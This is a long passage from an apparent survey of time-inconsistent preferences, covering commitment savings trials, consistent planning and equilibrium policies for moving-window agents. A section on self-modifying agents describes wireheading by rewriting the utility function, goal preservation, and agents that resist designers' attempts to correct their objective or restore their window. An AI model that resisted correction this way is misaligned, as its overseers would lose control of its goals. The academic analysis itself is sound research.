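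The objection is that she has no reason to finish the plan. By day 2 she has already had the benefit of her smaller first portion, and 0.55 of the cake is left. She would then do slightly better by eating 0.275 and saving 0.275 than by eating the 0.30 she had resolved on. If only the future counts in her decision, her earlier resolution gives her no reason to pass up this gain. McClennen's agent must let the past count for something, and the dispute is over whether that is rational.

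Gul and Pesendorfer remove the conflict between selves altogether. Their example is a consumer who chooses in period 0 between two assets. The liquid asset can pay for high consumption in either period 1 or period 2, while the illiquid one can pay for it only in period 2. She picks the illiquid asset. On the usual reading, her period 0 self gains at the expense of her period 1 self. On theirs, she has one ranking, which is the same in every period:

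1. hold the illiquid asset and consume little in period 1;
2. hold the liquid asset and consume a lot in period 1;
3. hold the liquid asset and consume little in period 1.

She is best off when she consumes little because she has no alternative, and worst off when she consumes little by resisting the temptation to consume more. The option of high consumption harms her just by being available, so the illiquid asset makes her better off in all periods. One can judge a policy, such as a tax on high consumption, just by asking whether she would vote for it in the period when it is introduced.

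They derive this from choices between menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later. Their main axiom is that the person regards the combination of two menus x and y as exactly as good as x or exactly as good as y. If she strictly prefers x to the combined menu, she must expect to choose something from y. An observer can therefore infer how she expects to behave from her choice of menu, without asking her. The axiom also rules out any preference for flexibility, which, according to Strotz, is what makes commitment rare.

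No choice she makes can confirm the temptation reading. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that both readings fit the same behaviour, so their conclusion that binding is good for her in every period comes from their interpretation, not the data. The temptation reading also fits the cake example poorly. On day 2 the eater departs from her plan to keep some cake for day 3. Calling this a temptation would imply that she is better off every day, including day 3, if she has nothing left to eat on day 3. Temptation may be the right word for a drinker who clears the whisky out of the house, but the eater changes her plan because she now considers a day she used to ignore.

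### Commitment accounts in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people would accept a restriction on their savings that offered no other benefit. With the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the island of Mindanao, they designed an account from which clients could not withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account and did not oblige anyone to make deposits. The bank allowed exceptions for illness, a death in the family or a move out of the area, which reduced some of the uncertainty that makes people reluctant to lock money away.

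Clients were randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited the first group to offer the account and the second to encourage saving in existing accounts, while the third received no visit. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were 16 percentage points more likely to accept than other women, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among men, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

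After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos more than the group without a visit. That difference was about $8, or roughly 80% of the average starting balance, and was again significant only at the 10% level. The average gain over the group that received only encouragement was 288 pesos and not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues did find that people with the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their balance at all. Half of the 202 accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, so a few people account for most of the effect, and some of it may be due to the visit rather than the lock. Of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, the owners of 109 left the money in. This is the best sign that clients valued the restriction,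 though inertia could also explain it.

A later Philippine trial used penalties as well as locks. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports on 913 people with low incomes, some of whom could open an account that committed them to regular deposits. According to a summary of the same title by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, clients chose their own goal, weekly deposit and penalty. If they fell more than two deposits behind, the bank closed the account and returned their savings minus the penalty. A second group could open an account with withdrawal limits. Everyone, including the comparison group, received a savings plan and a free ordinary account, so any difference between the groups was due to the commitment, not the advice.

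Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% opened one, and the offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos per person. The account with withdrawal limits was opened by 42% of those offered it, but the offer raised average savings by only 148 pesos per person. Yet 55% of the instalment clients defaulted and paid the penalty they had set for themselves, usually the equivalent of $3.50 to $7. Of the clients with withdrawal limits, 79% never made a second deposit, and those of them who had chosen a target amount could not withdraw their money until they reached it.

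John suggests that the penalties were too low, as we would expect if clients were partially naive about their present bias. Suppose that a deposit costs a client 100 on the day and brings her 105 later. Her present-bias factor β is 0.7, but she believes it will be 0.9. She expects the temptation to skip the deposit to be 100 − 0.9 × 105 = 5.5, so she chooses a penalty of 10. When the day comes, the temptation is 100 − 0.7 × 105 = 26.5, so she skips the deposit and loses the 10. With a penalty of 30 she would have saved, and with no penalty she would have lost nothing, so the penalty of 10 leaves her worse off than either. John concludes that a majority of clients appear to have chosen a harmful contract, even though the average effect on savings was large.

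Neither trial provides much evidence about moving windows. Nearly half of the Green Bank clients who opened an account were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration, and a fifth for education. Anyone who looks a year ahead can foresee such expenses and wants help resisting smaller pleasures in the meantime, which is the problem of present bias. A saver whose window ends before she retires doesn't want to commit to saving for retirement. Like the cake eater, she plans to have spent everything by the end of her window. She will later change her mind and decide to save more, and that is the change she might pay to prevent.

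### Saving more with each pay rise

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks employees to agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension account. They can leave at any time, so the commitment is weak. According to *Short Planning Horizons and the Save More Tomorrow Program* (Cottle Hunt and Findley, 2020), participants in the first trial raised their contributions from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over about three and a half years, and 98% were still in the scheme after two pay rises. But participants had chosen to join, and Ashraf and colleagues note that the trial was not randomised, so these figures do not show how much the scheme would raise an average employee's savings.

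Cottle Hunt and Findley modelled the scheme's effect on savers with a sliding horizon, like those of Caliendo and Aadland. The saver works from 25 to 65 and dies at 80. A fixed share of every pay rise goes into an account that she cannot touch until she retires, when it starts paying a constant income for life. She also has an ordinary account and can borrow freely at the market rate. They measured the benefit as the share of lifetime consumption that a participant could give up and still be as well off as a similar person outside the scheme.

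Without a public pension, a saver who looks five years ahead gains up to 13%, and one who looks fifteen years ahead gains about 3%. With a public pension as large as the American one, the saver with the five-year horizon gains only about 3%, because the pension already moves income into retirement. The best contribution in that case is around 40% of each pay rise. Cottle Hunt and Findley estimate that participants in the first trial contributed about 80%.

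In the model, the scheme works because the saver plans over a short window, which does not include the pension until a few years before she retires. Until then, it does not occur to her to spend the pension in advance, even though she can borrow. A far-sighted person who disliked the extra saving could borrow against the pension and spend as before. Hyperbolic discounters do this, so they gain little from the scheme when credit is easy to get.

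For the same reason, she would not choose to join. Contributions reduce her income inside the window and pay out beyond it, so by her objective at 30 the scheme is a pure loss. Cottle Hunt and Findley assume that she is enrolled when she starts work and stays in, and judge the result by her utility over her whole life. She gains by that standard, but through an employer's decision rather than precommitment in Strotz's sense. The scheme resembles the equal portions in the cake table, which are best over three days but worst by the day 1 objective.

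Employees in real pension plans are less passive than this. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied American company plans that enrol new employees automatically or raise their contributions every year unless they object. Only 40% of employees whose plan raised contributions by default accepted the first increase. Many employees changed jobs, and those who left often withdrew a large part of their savings. After accounting for this behaviour, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run and automatic increases by a further 0.3%. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, the same adjustment reduced the apparent gain at firms that added automatic increases to automatic enrolment from 1.8% of income to 0.3%.

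### Agents that can rewrite their objective

People mostly bind themselves by restricting their actions. A program that can edit its own code could change what its later versions try to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would want to do this. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action after any possible history.

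Suppose that the agent considers an action a and a next policy π₂. It could value this choice at

Q₁(a, π₂) = E[u₁ + γ · V₁(π₂)]

Here u₁ is the reward for the action by today's utility function, and V₁(π₂) is the value, also by today's utility function, of what the agent will do if it follows π₂. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that reasons like this realistic. They compare it with two others:

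- An ignorant agent also uses today's utility function but assumes that its present policy will remain in force whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident.
- A hedonistic agent values future events by the utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that gives the maximum score to everything.

They illustrate this with a chess program that receives rewards for winning and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent would not, because its later version would stop trying to win, which scores lower under its current utility function. Their main theorem generalises the example by showing that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it gives itself also chooses actions that are optimal by the first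 utility function. This supports AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's earlier argument that capable agents will tend to preserve their goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. It also assumes that the agent discounts geometrically, with a factor γ that no modification can change. The result covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches.

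The theorem's assumption about γ excludes moving windows, so what follows is an inference from it. Suppose an agent with a window of H steps foresees its own re-planning and judges its successors by today's objective. If it leaves its code alone, its next version will maximise rewards over a window that ends one step later. By today's objective, that version can do no better than one that keeps today's end date, and it will do worse whenever the later date leads it to give up something inside today's window. Preserving a goal normally means leaving the code unchanged, but this agent has to change its code to keep today's goal. If rewriting doesn't reduce its rewards, it therefore has a reason to replace its moving window with a fixed deadline at step H. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that, up to a common factor, no other set of weights for those H steps is certain to preserve its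 plans.

For the cake eater, a fixed deadline would achieve what she was willing to give up 29% of the cake for. It would also avoid part of the drawback that Strotz thought made commitment rare. An agent with a fixed deadline can still change its actions when it learns something new about its circumstances, and loses only the chance to discover that it had the wrong objective. Money in a locked account stays there whatever its owner learns.

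The result could be bad for the agent's designer. After step H, nothing has any weight, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. For example, the earlier controller with a window of 3 would stop controlling the state once its first window had passed. The inconsistent version would have served its designer better, because the designer wanted low costs indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent also resists designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function. An agent that had given itself a deadline would likewise resist attempts to restore its moving window, at least until the deadline passed.

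An ordinary receding-horizon controller would not do any of this, even if it could edit its code. Like the ignorant agent, it does not predict its own re-planning, so it calculates no benefit from changing itself.

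## Choosing the best plan that will be followed

An agent that foresees its changes of mind, but has no lock, penalty or reliable friend to prevent them, can still choose the best plan that it will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. Later economists corrected a mistake in his account of which plan that is, and in doing so came to treat a person's successive selves as players in a game.

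### Strotz's tangency rule

Strotz gave the agent control over a short interval, from τ to τ + Δ. Consumption before the interval is history. The agent also treats consumption after the interval as settled, which fixes the amount available inside it. All it can do is move consumption around within the interval, so the condition for a best plan applies only there:

λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t), for τ ≤ t < τ + Δ

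As Δ shrinks to zero, only the date τ is left. Since λ(0) = 1, the condition becomes

λ′(0) = −u_C′(τ)/u_C(τ)

This must hold at every date τ, so marginal utility rises at the same constant rate along the whole plan. An exponential discounter with weights kᵗ would choose exactly this plan if

k = e^(λ′(0))

k is the discount rate of the exponential curve that is tangent to the true discount function at the present date. The agent behaves as if it discounted exponentially at the rate at which its true weights start to fall, and the rest of its discount function has no effect. Strotz supposed that parents and social pressure teach people to substitute this exponential function for their true one. He explained splurges and binges as lapses in which people follow their true function again.

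The rule gives strange results for the discount functions that interested Strotz most. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day gives a reward 30 days away a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14. The rule replaces this weight with e^(−6), or about 0.0025, which is less than a fiftieth as large. Strotz called consistent planners thrifty, but someone who followed this rule would value that reward far less than her own discount function does.

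The problem is easier to see with a flat window. Its weights are constant at first, so λ′(0) = 0 and k = 1, and the agent should count every date up to the end equally. The eater whose cake keeps for a hundred days would then eat 1% of the original cake each day, whether she looked ten days ahead or ten minutes, because the rule does not depend on the window's length.

Near the end of the paper, Strotz considered whether to teach people to discount at this particular rate, but he had a doubt: "Why should this be the appropriate value?"

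### Pollak's correction

The mistake is to treat consumption after the interval as settled. If the agent consumes less now, its later selves inherit more and will divide the extra as they see fit. To decide how much to leave, today's self must therefore predict how that amount will change what they do. The economist Robert Pollak made this correction in *Consistent Planning* (1968). According to Tyson, Pollak also seems to have introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated".

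In *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Encarnacion describes Pollak's procedure, which starts with a finite number of decision dates. The procedure first finds the path the agent will prefer at the last date, for each stock it might have left. For the date before, it finds the best path among those that continue as the last self would choose. Working back in this way gives a plan for the first date that every later self will follow. Pollak then let the number of decision dates grow without limit and assumed that the plan would converge to a definite path.

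For logarithmic utility, he showed that this path is the same as the naive one. With a ten-day window, the owner of the hundred-day cake eats at a rate of a tenth of what is left per day, whether or not she foresees her changes of mind. Under Strotz's rule she would instead eat a hundredth of the original cake per day, so the rule cannot be right. Encarnacion writes that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

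Encarnacion accepted neither solution. Pollak's procedure only predicts what later selves will freely choose, but Encarnacion thought it limited what they may do and so involved a kind of precommitment. His alternative keeps exponential weights but sets their rate so that the present has the same share of the total weight as under the true discount function. For the hundred-day cake, this gives a rate of about 10% a day and a path almost identical to Pollak's.

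The three-day cake shows that this agreement is a coincidence. The eater's true weights on day 1 are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Exponential weights with the same total are 1, 0.618 and 0.382, which give portions of 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191 under logarithmic utility. On day 2, the eater still prefers to halve what is left, which is half the cake, so she abandons the plan.

Strotz's rule fails on day 1 instead. Today and tomorrow have equal weight, so the rule prescribes three equal portions. The agent would follow this plan on day 2 but not on day 1. By her day 1 objective, equal portions have a utility of 2 ln(1/3), about −2.20, while eating half the cake and deciding on day 2 how to divide the rest has a utility of about −2.08.

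Applying the rule to whole days slightly misrepresents Strotz, who distinguished two discrete versions of his problem. In the first, each self chooses only its own period's consumption. In the second, a self divides total consumption between two periods at a time. He said that only the second version matched his continuous model. Later work has mostly used the first, which he thought more complex and less fruitful.

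### Solving the three-day cake backwards

On day 2 the eater halves what she finds, and this is true for any utility function with falling marginal utility. On day 1 she therefore knows that if she eats c₁, tomorrow's portion will be (1 − c₁)/2, and she maximises

u(c₁) + u((1 − c₁)/2)

The naive eater maximises u(c₁) + u(1 − c₁) instead, so she always starts with half the cake.

For the sophisticated eater, the best first portion satisfies

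u′(c₁) = ½ · u′((1 − c₁)/2)

The factor of ½ appears because she will eat only half of each saved crumb on day 2. The other half goes to day 3, which she does not count, so saving is less worthwhile. But her day 2 portion will be smaller than the naive eater expects, so an extra crumb will be worth more then, which makes saving more worthwhile.

The shape of the utility function decides which effect is stronger. Suppose that marginal utility is c^(−θ), where a larger θ means a stronger wish for even portions. The equation then gives

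c₁ = 1/(1 + 2^(1 − 1/θ))

With logarithmic utility, θ = 1 and the two effects cancel. Up to a constant factor, √c has θ = 1/2 and −1/c has θ = 2. The last two columns of the table give the size of cake that, divided in the best way, would be as good as each path for someone who counted all three days equally.

| Utility | First portion, naive | First portion, sophisticated | Each later portion, sophisticated | Three-day worth, naive | Three-day worth, sophisticated |
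|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ln c | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| −1/c | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Judged by the day 1 objective, foresight cannot hurt the eater here, because she will eat half the remainder on day 2 in either case and only the sophisticated eater allows for it. Judged over all three days, foresight helps if her utility is −1/c and hurts if it is √c. With √c, she saves less when she foresees that half her savings will go to day 3, which she does not care about on day 1, leaving less for day 3.

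### Whether foresight raises saving

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, proved that θ = 1 is still the dividing line for any number of periods and any positive discount weights, including weights that change with age. If θ is above 1, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive agent in every period except the last two, when they save the same share. If θ is below 1, she saves a smaller share, with the same exception. At θ = 1 the shares are equal, as Pollak had found. Groneck and colleagues call the result surprising because the two agents differ only because of the discount weights, yet the weights don't affect which of them saves more.

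Groneck and colleagues point out that a sophisticated person's later selves will be sophisticated too. This is their reply to the expectation that the direction depends on the bias, so that a present-biased person, who saves too little by her earlier standards, would save more if she understood her bias. That reasoning treats her later selves as naive.

Their proof for three periods is short. Let m be the share of the remaining cake that day 2 will eat, and n the share that day 1 would like it to eat. The sophisticated agent eats at least as much on day 1 as the naive agent exactly when

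m · (n/m)^θ + (1 − m) · ((1 − n)/(1 − m))^θ ≤ 1

The average of the ratios n/m and (1 − n)/(1 − m), with weights m and 1 − m, is 1. By Jensen's inequality, raising the ratios to a power θ below 1 makes the average less than 1, and a power above 1 makes it greater than 1. The discount weights enter only through m and n, so they can change the size of the gap from 1 but not its direction. A flat window is a limiting case because it gives some dates no weight. With n = 1 and m = 1/2, the left-hand side is 2^(θ−1), which is at most 1 if θ is at most 1.

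The gap depends on how far apart m and n are. With θ = 2, a present-biased eater who gives each later day half the weight of the current one eats 41.4% of the cake on day 1 if she is naive and 41.1% if she is sophisticated. The gap is larger for the eater with the two-day window, 50% against 41.4%, because her plans change much more from day 1 to day 2.

For a cake that keeps for a long time, the gap has a simple formula. Suppose that every later self eats at a rate of q times what is left. After s days they are eating a crumb saved today at the rate q · e^(−qs), and because portions have shrunk by then, it is worth e^(θqs) times as much as it would be today. The present self counts only the next H days. It is content to eat at the rate q as well if saving a crumb is worth exactly as much as eating it:

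q · ∫₀ᴴ e^((θ−1)qs) ds = 1, so q = ln θ/((θ − 1)H)

As θ approaches 1, q approaches 1/H, which is the naive eater's rate for every θ. With a ten-day window and the end of the cake far off, the sophisticated eater consumes 6.9% of the remaining cake each day if utility is −1/c and 13.9% if it is √c, compared with 10% for the naive eater.

Groneck and colleagues think their result matters for policy, because governments could run awareness campaigns alongside financial incentives if understanding one's own inconsistency reliably raised saving. The result extends to savers who face risky returns or choose between assets, but it fails if future wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. In those cases, the share of wealth that tomorrow's self consumes depends on how much today's self leaves. Only a sophisticated agent realises that it can influence this share, so the two kinds of agent behave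 differently even with logarithmic utility.

In the simpler setting, we can tell whether a person with logarithmic utility is naive or sophisticated from her demand for commitment, but not from data on her consumption, because only a sophisticated person would pay for commitment.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, found two other classes of preferences for which naive and sophisticated choices agree. In one, a consumer's spending in the first of three periods does not depend on prices in the later two. Her choices then look exactly like those of someone with a single, unchanging objective, as the logarithmic cake eater's do. Selden and Wei call such consumers effectively consistent and show that no sequence of market trades can impoverish them by exploiting their changes of mind.

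### One player for each step

Lattimore and Hutter extended Pollak's approach to their age-dependent weights and to random environments. They treat each time step as a separate player, who chooses only that step's action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by that step's weights. Under an equilibrium policy, no player can gain by choosing a different action, given what the others do. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy never leads to. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

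In the first example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at step 2 between taking 3 immediately and taking 1 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and at step 2 it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

| Sequence of rewards | Value to step 1 | Value to step 2 |
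|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues, expecting 9, but gets 5 because it takes the immediate reward at step 2. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, for a value of 8.

Suppose now that the immediate reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. At step 2 the agent then prefers to wait, so at step 1 it can safely continue and get its 9. Lowering a reward has made the agent better off by its step 1 preferences. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum of rewards could not behave like this. If it preferred the sequence 1, 1, 3 to the 4 in the second problem, it would also prefer it in the first, where the same sequence is available. Lattimore and Hutter combine the two problems in one environment, with an even chance of facing either, to prove that some equilibrium policies do not maximise a weighted sum of rewards for any fixed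 set of weights. Effective consistency is therefore a special case, and consistent planning is not in general equivalent to replacing the agent's discount function with a better-behaved one, contrary to what Strotz believed.

### Collecting the growing prize

The naive agent with a two-step window never takes the prize, which is worth t/(t+1) at step t. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will actually do at the next step. If it will take the prize at step t + 1, it should wait at step t, because the prize will be larger by then. Otherwise it should take the prize at step t, because anything after step t + 1 lies outside its current window.

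Steps at which the agent would take the prize therefore alternate with steps at which it would wait. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that there are exactly two equilibrium policies. One is to take the prize at any odd step, which earns 1/2 at step 1. The other is to take it at any even step, which earns 2/3 at step 2. Under either policy the agent collects a prize, whereas a naive agent with the same weights gets nothing.

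The same argument applies to a window of H steps. The agent at step t should wait if it would take the prize at any of the next H − 1 steps, since the prize would then be larger and still inside its window. Otherwise it should take the prize at step t. So if it would take the prize at step t, it would wait at each of the next H − 1 steps. It waits at step t + 1 only if it would take the prize at a later step in the window starting there, and step t + H is the only one left. The steps at which it would take the prize are therefore exactly H apart. The first can be any step from 1 to H, so there are H equilibrium policies.

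| Window | Equilibrium policies | Smallest prize collected | Largest prize collected | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0 |

The largest prize in each row is H/(H+1), which the agent would plan at step 1 to collect if it could bind itself. In the best equilibrium, it gets this prize without a commitment device. The agent takes the prize at step H because, if it waited, it would not take the prize until step 2H, which is just outside its window at step H.

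These counts include only policies without randomness. With a two-step window, there are also equilibria in which the agent takes the prize with probability 1 − 1/t² at each step t from the second onwards. The prize is larger at the next step, but the chance that the agent will wait again exactly offsets the gain, so at every step the agent is indifferent between taking the prize and waiting.

### Ties and missing equilibria

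Each example so far has at least one equilibrium, but one may not exist when choices are continuous and a later self is indifferent between two of them. Suppose that a person decides how much of $100 to leave for tomorrow. Tomorrow's self will put the money in a pension if it finds less than $50, gamble it away if it finds more, and be indifferent at exactly $50. Today's self wants as much as possible to reach the pension. If tomorrow's self would gamble the $50 and money is perfectly divisible, today's self has no best amount to leave, because for any amount below $50 it could leave slightly more.

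The problem disappears if we assume that tomorrow's self settles ties in favour of today's, since the best amount is then $50. But with three or more selves, two earlier ones may want the same tie settled differently. Gul and Pesendorfer built on a 1973 example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari and showed that Strotz's model may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options. They proposed an approximation that is always well defined and that nobody could tell apart from Strotz's model by observing choices.

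In *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* (1973), Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues proved a theorem on when a sophisticated solution exists and is unique. But Selden and Wei cite the same paper for the point that, under their own standard assumptions on preferences over three periods, the sophisticated path may not be unique, although the naive path always is. Steven Goldman returned to the question in *Consistent Plans* (1980), and Lattimore and Hutter credit him, Peleg and Yaari with a partial answer for continuous problems.

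Whether a consistent plan exists also depends on what later selves may take into account. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, studied plans in which each decision depends on the past only through present circumstances, such as the stock that remains. Such consistent plans do not generally exist, but the paper showed that they do for problems with a final date if production is uncertain. In the pension example, randomness helps because today's self no longer controls exactly how much tomorrow's self will find. The sudden switch at $50 becomes a gradual rise in the probability of gambling, so there is again a best amount to leave.

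Lattimore and Hutter avoid these difficulties by allowing only finitely many actions and observations at each step. They also assume that the expected value of the remaining rewards, weighted by any given step's weights, shrinks to zero as time passes. A moving window always satisfies this second assumption, because each step's weights are zero after H steps. They prove that at least one equilibrium policy exists under these conditions, even if the problem never ends.

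The proof sets all rewards after step N to zero, then uses backward induction to find an equilibrium of the shortened problem. As N grows, the resulting policies may not converge, but some subsequence of them always does, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original problem.

The growing prize shows why the agent's early choices may not settle down as the final step N moves later. When the prize disappears after step N, an agent that still has the chance at step N will take it. With a two-step window, the agent would wait at step N − 1, take the prize at step N − 2, and keep alternating back to step 1. It therefore takes the prize at step 2 if N is even and at step 1 if N is odd. Moving the final step from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001 changes what the agent does at step 1, although it cares about only two steps at a time.

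### Which equilibrium to follow

When several equilibria exist, consistent planning does not specify which one the agent should follow, and the choice can affect its reward. Lattimore and Hutter call this a normal but unfortunate problem with subgame-perfect equilibrium. They note that the policy is unique if the agent is never indifferent between two policies at any step, but an agent with a moving window is indifferent to everything beyond it. They also show that the choice among equilibria makes no difference at any step if, whenever the agent is indifferent between two policies at one step, it is indifferent between them at every other step. A moving window fails this condition too, because the agent will later care about rewards that lie beyond its current window.

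Models of saving have the same problem. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied a present-biased saver in *Consumption–Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (2003). Their model gives a definite answer if the saver's life has a known end, but it has a continuum of equilibria if there is no end, even when consumption can depend only on current wealth. Two people with the same preferences and wealth may therefore save different amounts because they expect different behavior from their later selves. To predict how a tax would affect such savers, an economist must also assume something about these expectations.

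Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose the policy, since it moves first. This works only if later players treat that choice as settled. With the growing prize and a two-step window, the player at step 1 would choose the even policy and wait, because that gives it 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the player at step 2 moves first in what remains of the problem, so by the same reasoning it can choose the odd policy, which gives it 3/4 at step 3 instead of 2/3 now. If every player does this, the agent waits forever, just like the naive one.

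Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning therefore needs a stricter standard than subgame-perfect equilibrium, and proposes one. He links it to the similar question of whether a group's members would later agree to replace one equilibrium with another. The growing prize is a hard case for any standard of this kind. Under each of the H policies, the self due to take the prize would rather switch to the policy under which the self at the last step of its window takes it, so no policy would survive if every self could switch to any equilibrium it preferred.

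The choice of plan could instead depend on the agent's history. A policy that the agent adopted at the start, or that its designer built in, gives each step a reason to expect the others to follow it, and no step gains by departing alone. This requires less of the agent than McClennen's resoluteness does. But the agent has to keep track of which step it is on, because no deterministic equilibrium treats all steps alike. If every step would take the prize, step 1 would do better to wait, and if none would, step 1 should take it.

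A unique equilibrium can be unsatisfactory too. With logarithmic utility, the cake eater's only equilibrium path is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The selves on days 1 and 2 would both prefer the resolute eater's portions of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, but the day 2 self would not stick to them. So the best plan that will be followed may be worse for some selves, and better for none, than a plan they could adopt if they could make binding agreements.

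It is also debatable whether each self should trust the prediction that later selves will follow the policy. Under the even policy for the growing prize, the agent takes the prize at step 2, so it can reach step 5 only if an earlier self has departed from the policy. The self at step 5 must still assume that the self at step 6 will follow it. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that it is not always clear that an agent should play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their agent must also know exactly what weights it will have at every future step. They see the lack of a unique solution as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

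## Computing and learning plans that will be followed

An agent can find an equilibrium policy by working backwards if its problem has a last step and few possible states. For problems without an end, researchers usually rely on the Bellman equation. It also underlies most of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] }

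Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the highest expected total reward from s onwards. With geometric discounting, a factor γ multiplies V(s′). The equation works because today's self and tomorrow's self both want to maximise the expected total reward from s′ onwards.

With a moving window, tomorrow's self maximises the rewards of the H steps that start tomorrow, while today's self counts only the first H − 1 of them. So the calculation has to separate how later selves choose from how the present self values their choices.

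### A recursion for the moving window

Let π be one policy that all selves share, and let W(h, s) be the expected reward over the next h steps from state s if they all follow it. (The state includes the step number where that matters.) Then W(0, s) = 0 and

W(h, s) = r(s, π(s)) + E[W(h − 1, s′)]

This equation contains no maximum, because it only adds up what the policy will earn. The choice comes in separately. In every state, π(s) must be an action a that maximises

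r(s, a) + E[W(H − 1, s′)]

A naive agent instead computes

M(h, s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + E[M(h − 1, s′)] }

for h = 1, 2 and so on up to H, and takes the action that is best for h = H. Each h has its own best action in this recursion, so the agent expects its next self to act as if H − 1 steps were left, when that self will again have H. The naive recursion is easy to solve, one h at a time. The equilibrium conditions are circular, since π depends on W and W depends on π.

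Present bias needs only two functions. With the β and δ of O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, they are

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + δ · E[V(s′)]

U(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + βδ · E[V(s′)] }

where π(s) is the action that attains the maximum. The present self maximises U, but earlier selves care about V. If β = 1 the two coincide and the Bellman equation returns.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives a Bellman-type equation for general discount functions, with the weights fixed to the starting date, as in the survival-weights case. The equation gives the first self's best plan, but an agent that restarted its discount function at every step would not follow that plan.

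### Naive and equilibrium control compared

In *Here, there and everywhere*, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) numerically compare precommitted, naive and equilibrium control on a linear–quadratic problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, and costs are quadratic. The inconsistency in their model arises because the agent judges future states relative to the state it is in when it plans, so its reference point shifts whenever the state changes. They show that non-exponential discounting is a special case, in which the reference point is the time at which the agent plans. Their theory lets the agent steer the state but not change how much random noise affects it.

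The earlier control example allows the same comparison for a moving window. The state x becomes 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². Suppose that every self applies u = −kx, which multiplies the state by q = 2 − k at each step. The cost of the next h steps is then w_h · x², with

w_h = (1 + k²)(1 + q² + … + q^(2(h−1)))

The present self minimises x² + u² + w_{H−1} · (2x + u)², so an equilibrium requires k = 2w_{H−1}/(1 + w_{H−1}). For a window of 2, this becomes k³ − 2k² + 2k − 2 = 0, whose only real solution is k ≈ 1.544.

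| Window | Agent | State multiplied by | Cost over the first window | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Naive | 1 | 4.00 | Infinite |
| 2 | Equilibrium | 0.456 | 4.09 | 4.273 |
| 3 | Naive | 0.5 | 4.27 | 4.333 |
| 3 | Equilibrium | 0.389 | 4.22 | 4.236 |

With a window of 2, the naive controller never brings the state to rest, while the equilibrium controller comes within 1% of the best possible total cost. The naive controller plans as if it will apply no control at the next step, so it underestimates the cost of leaving a large state. The equilibrium controller accounts for the control effort it will actually use on the remaining state at the next step, so it applies stronger control now.

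However, the equilibrium controller does slightly worse than the naive one on its own two-step objective, scoring 4.09 against 4.00, where lower is better. This is because it also pushes harder at the next step, which raises the score within the present window but helps mostly after that window ends. A controller that could commit to its first plan would score only 3.00 over those two steps and leave the state at 2.

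### Policy iteration can go round in circles

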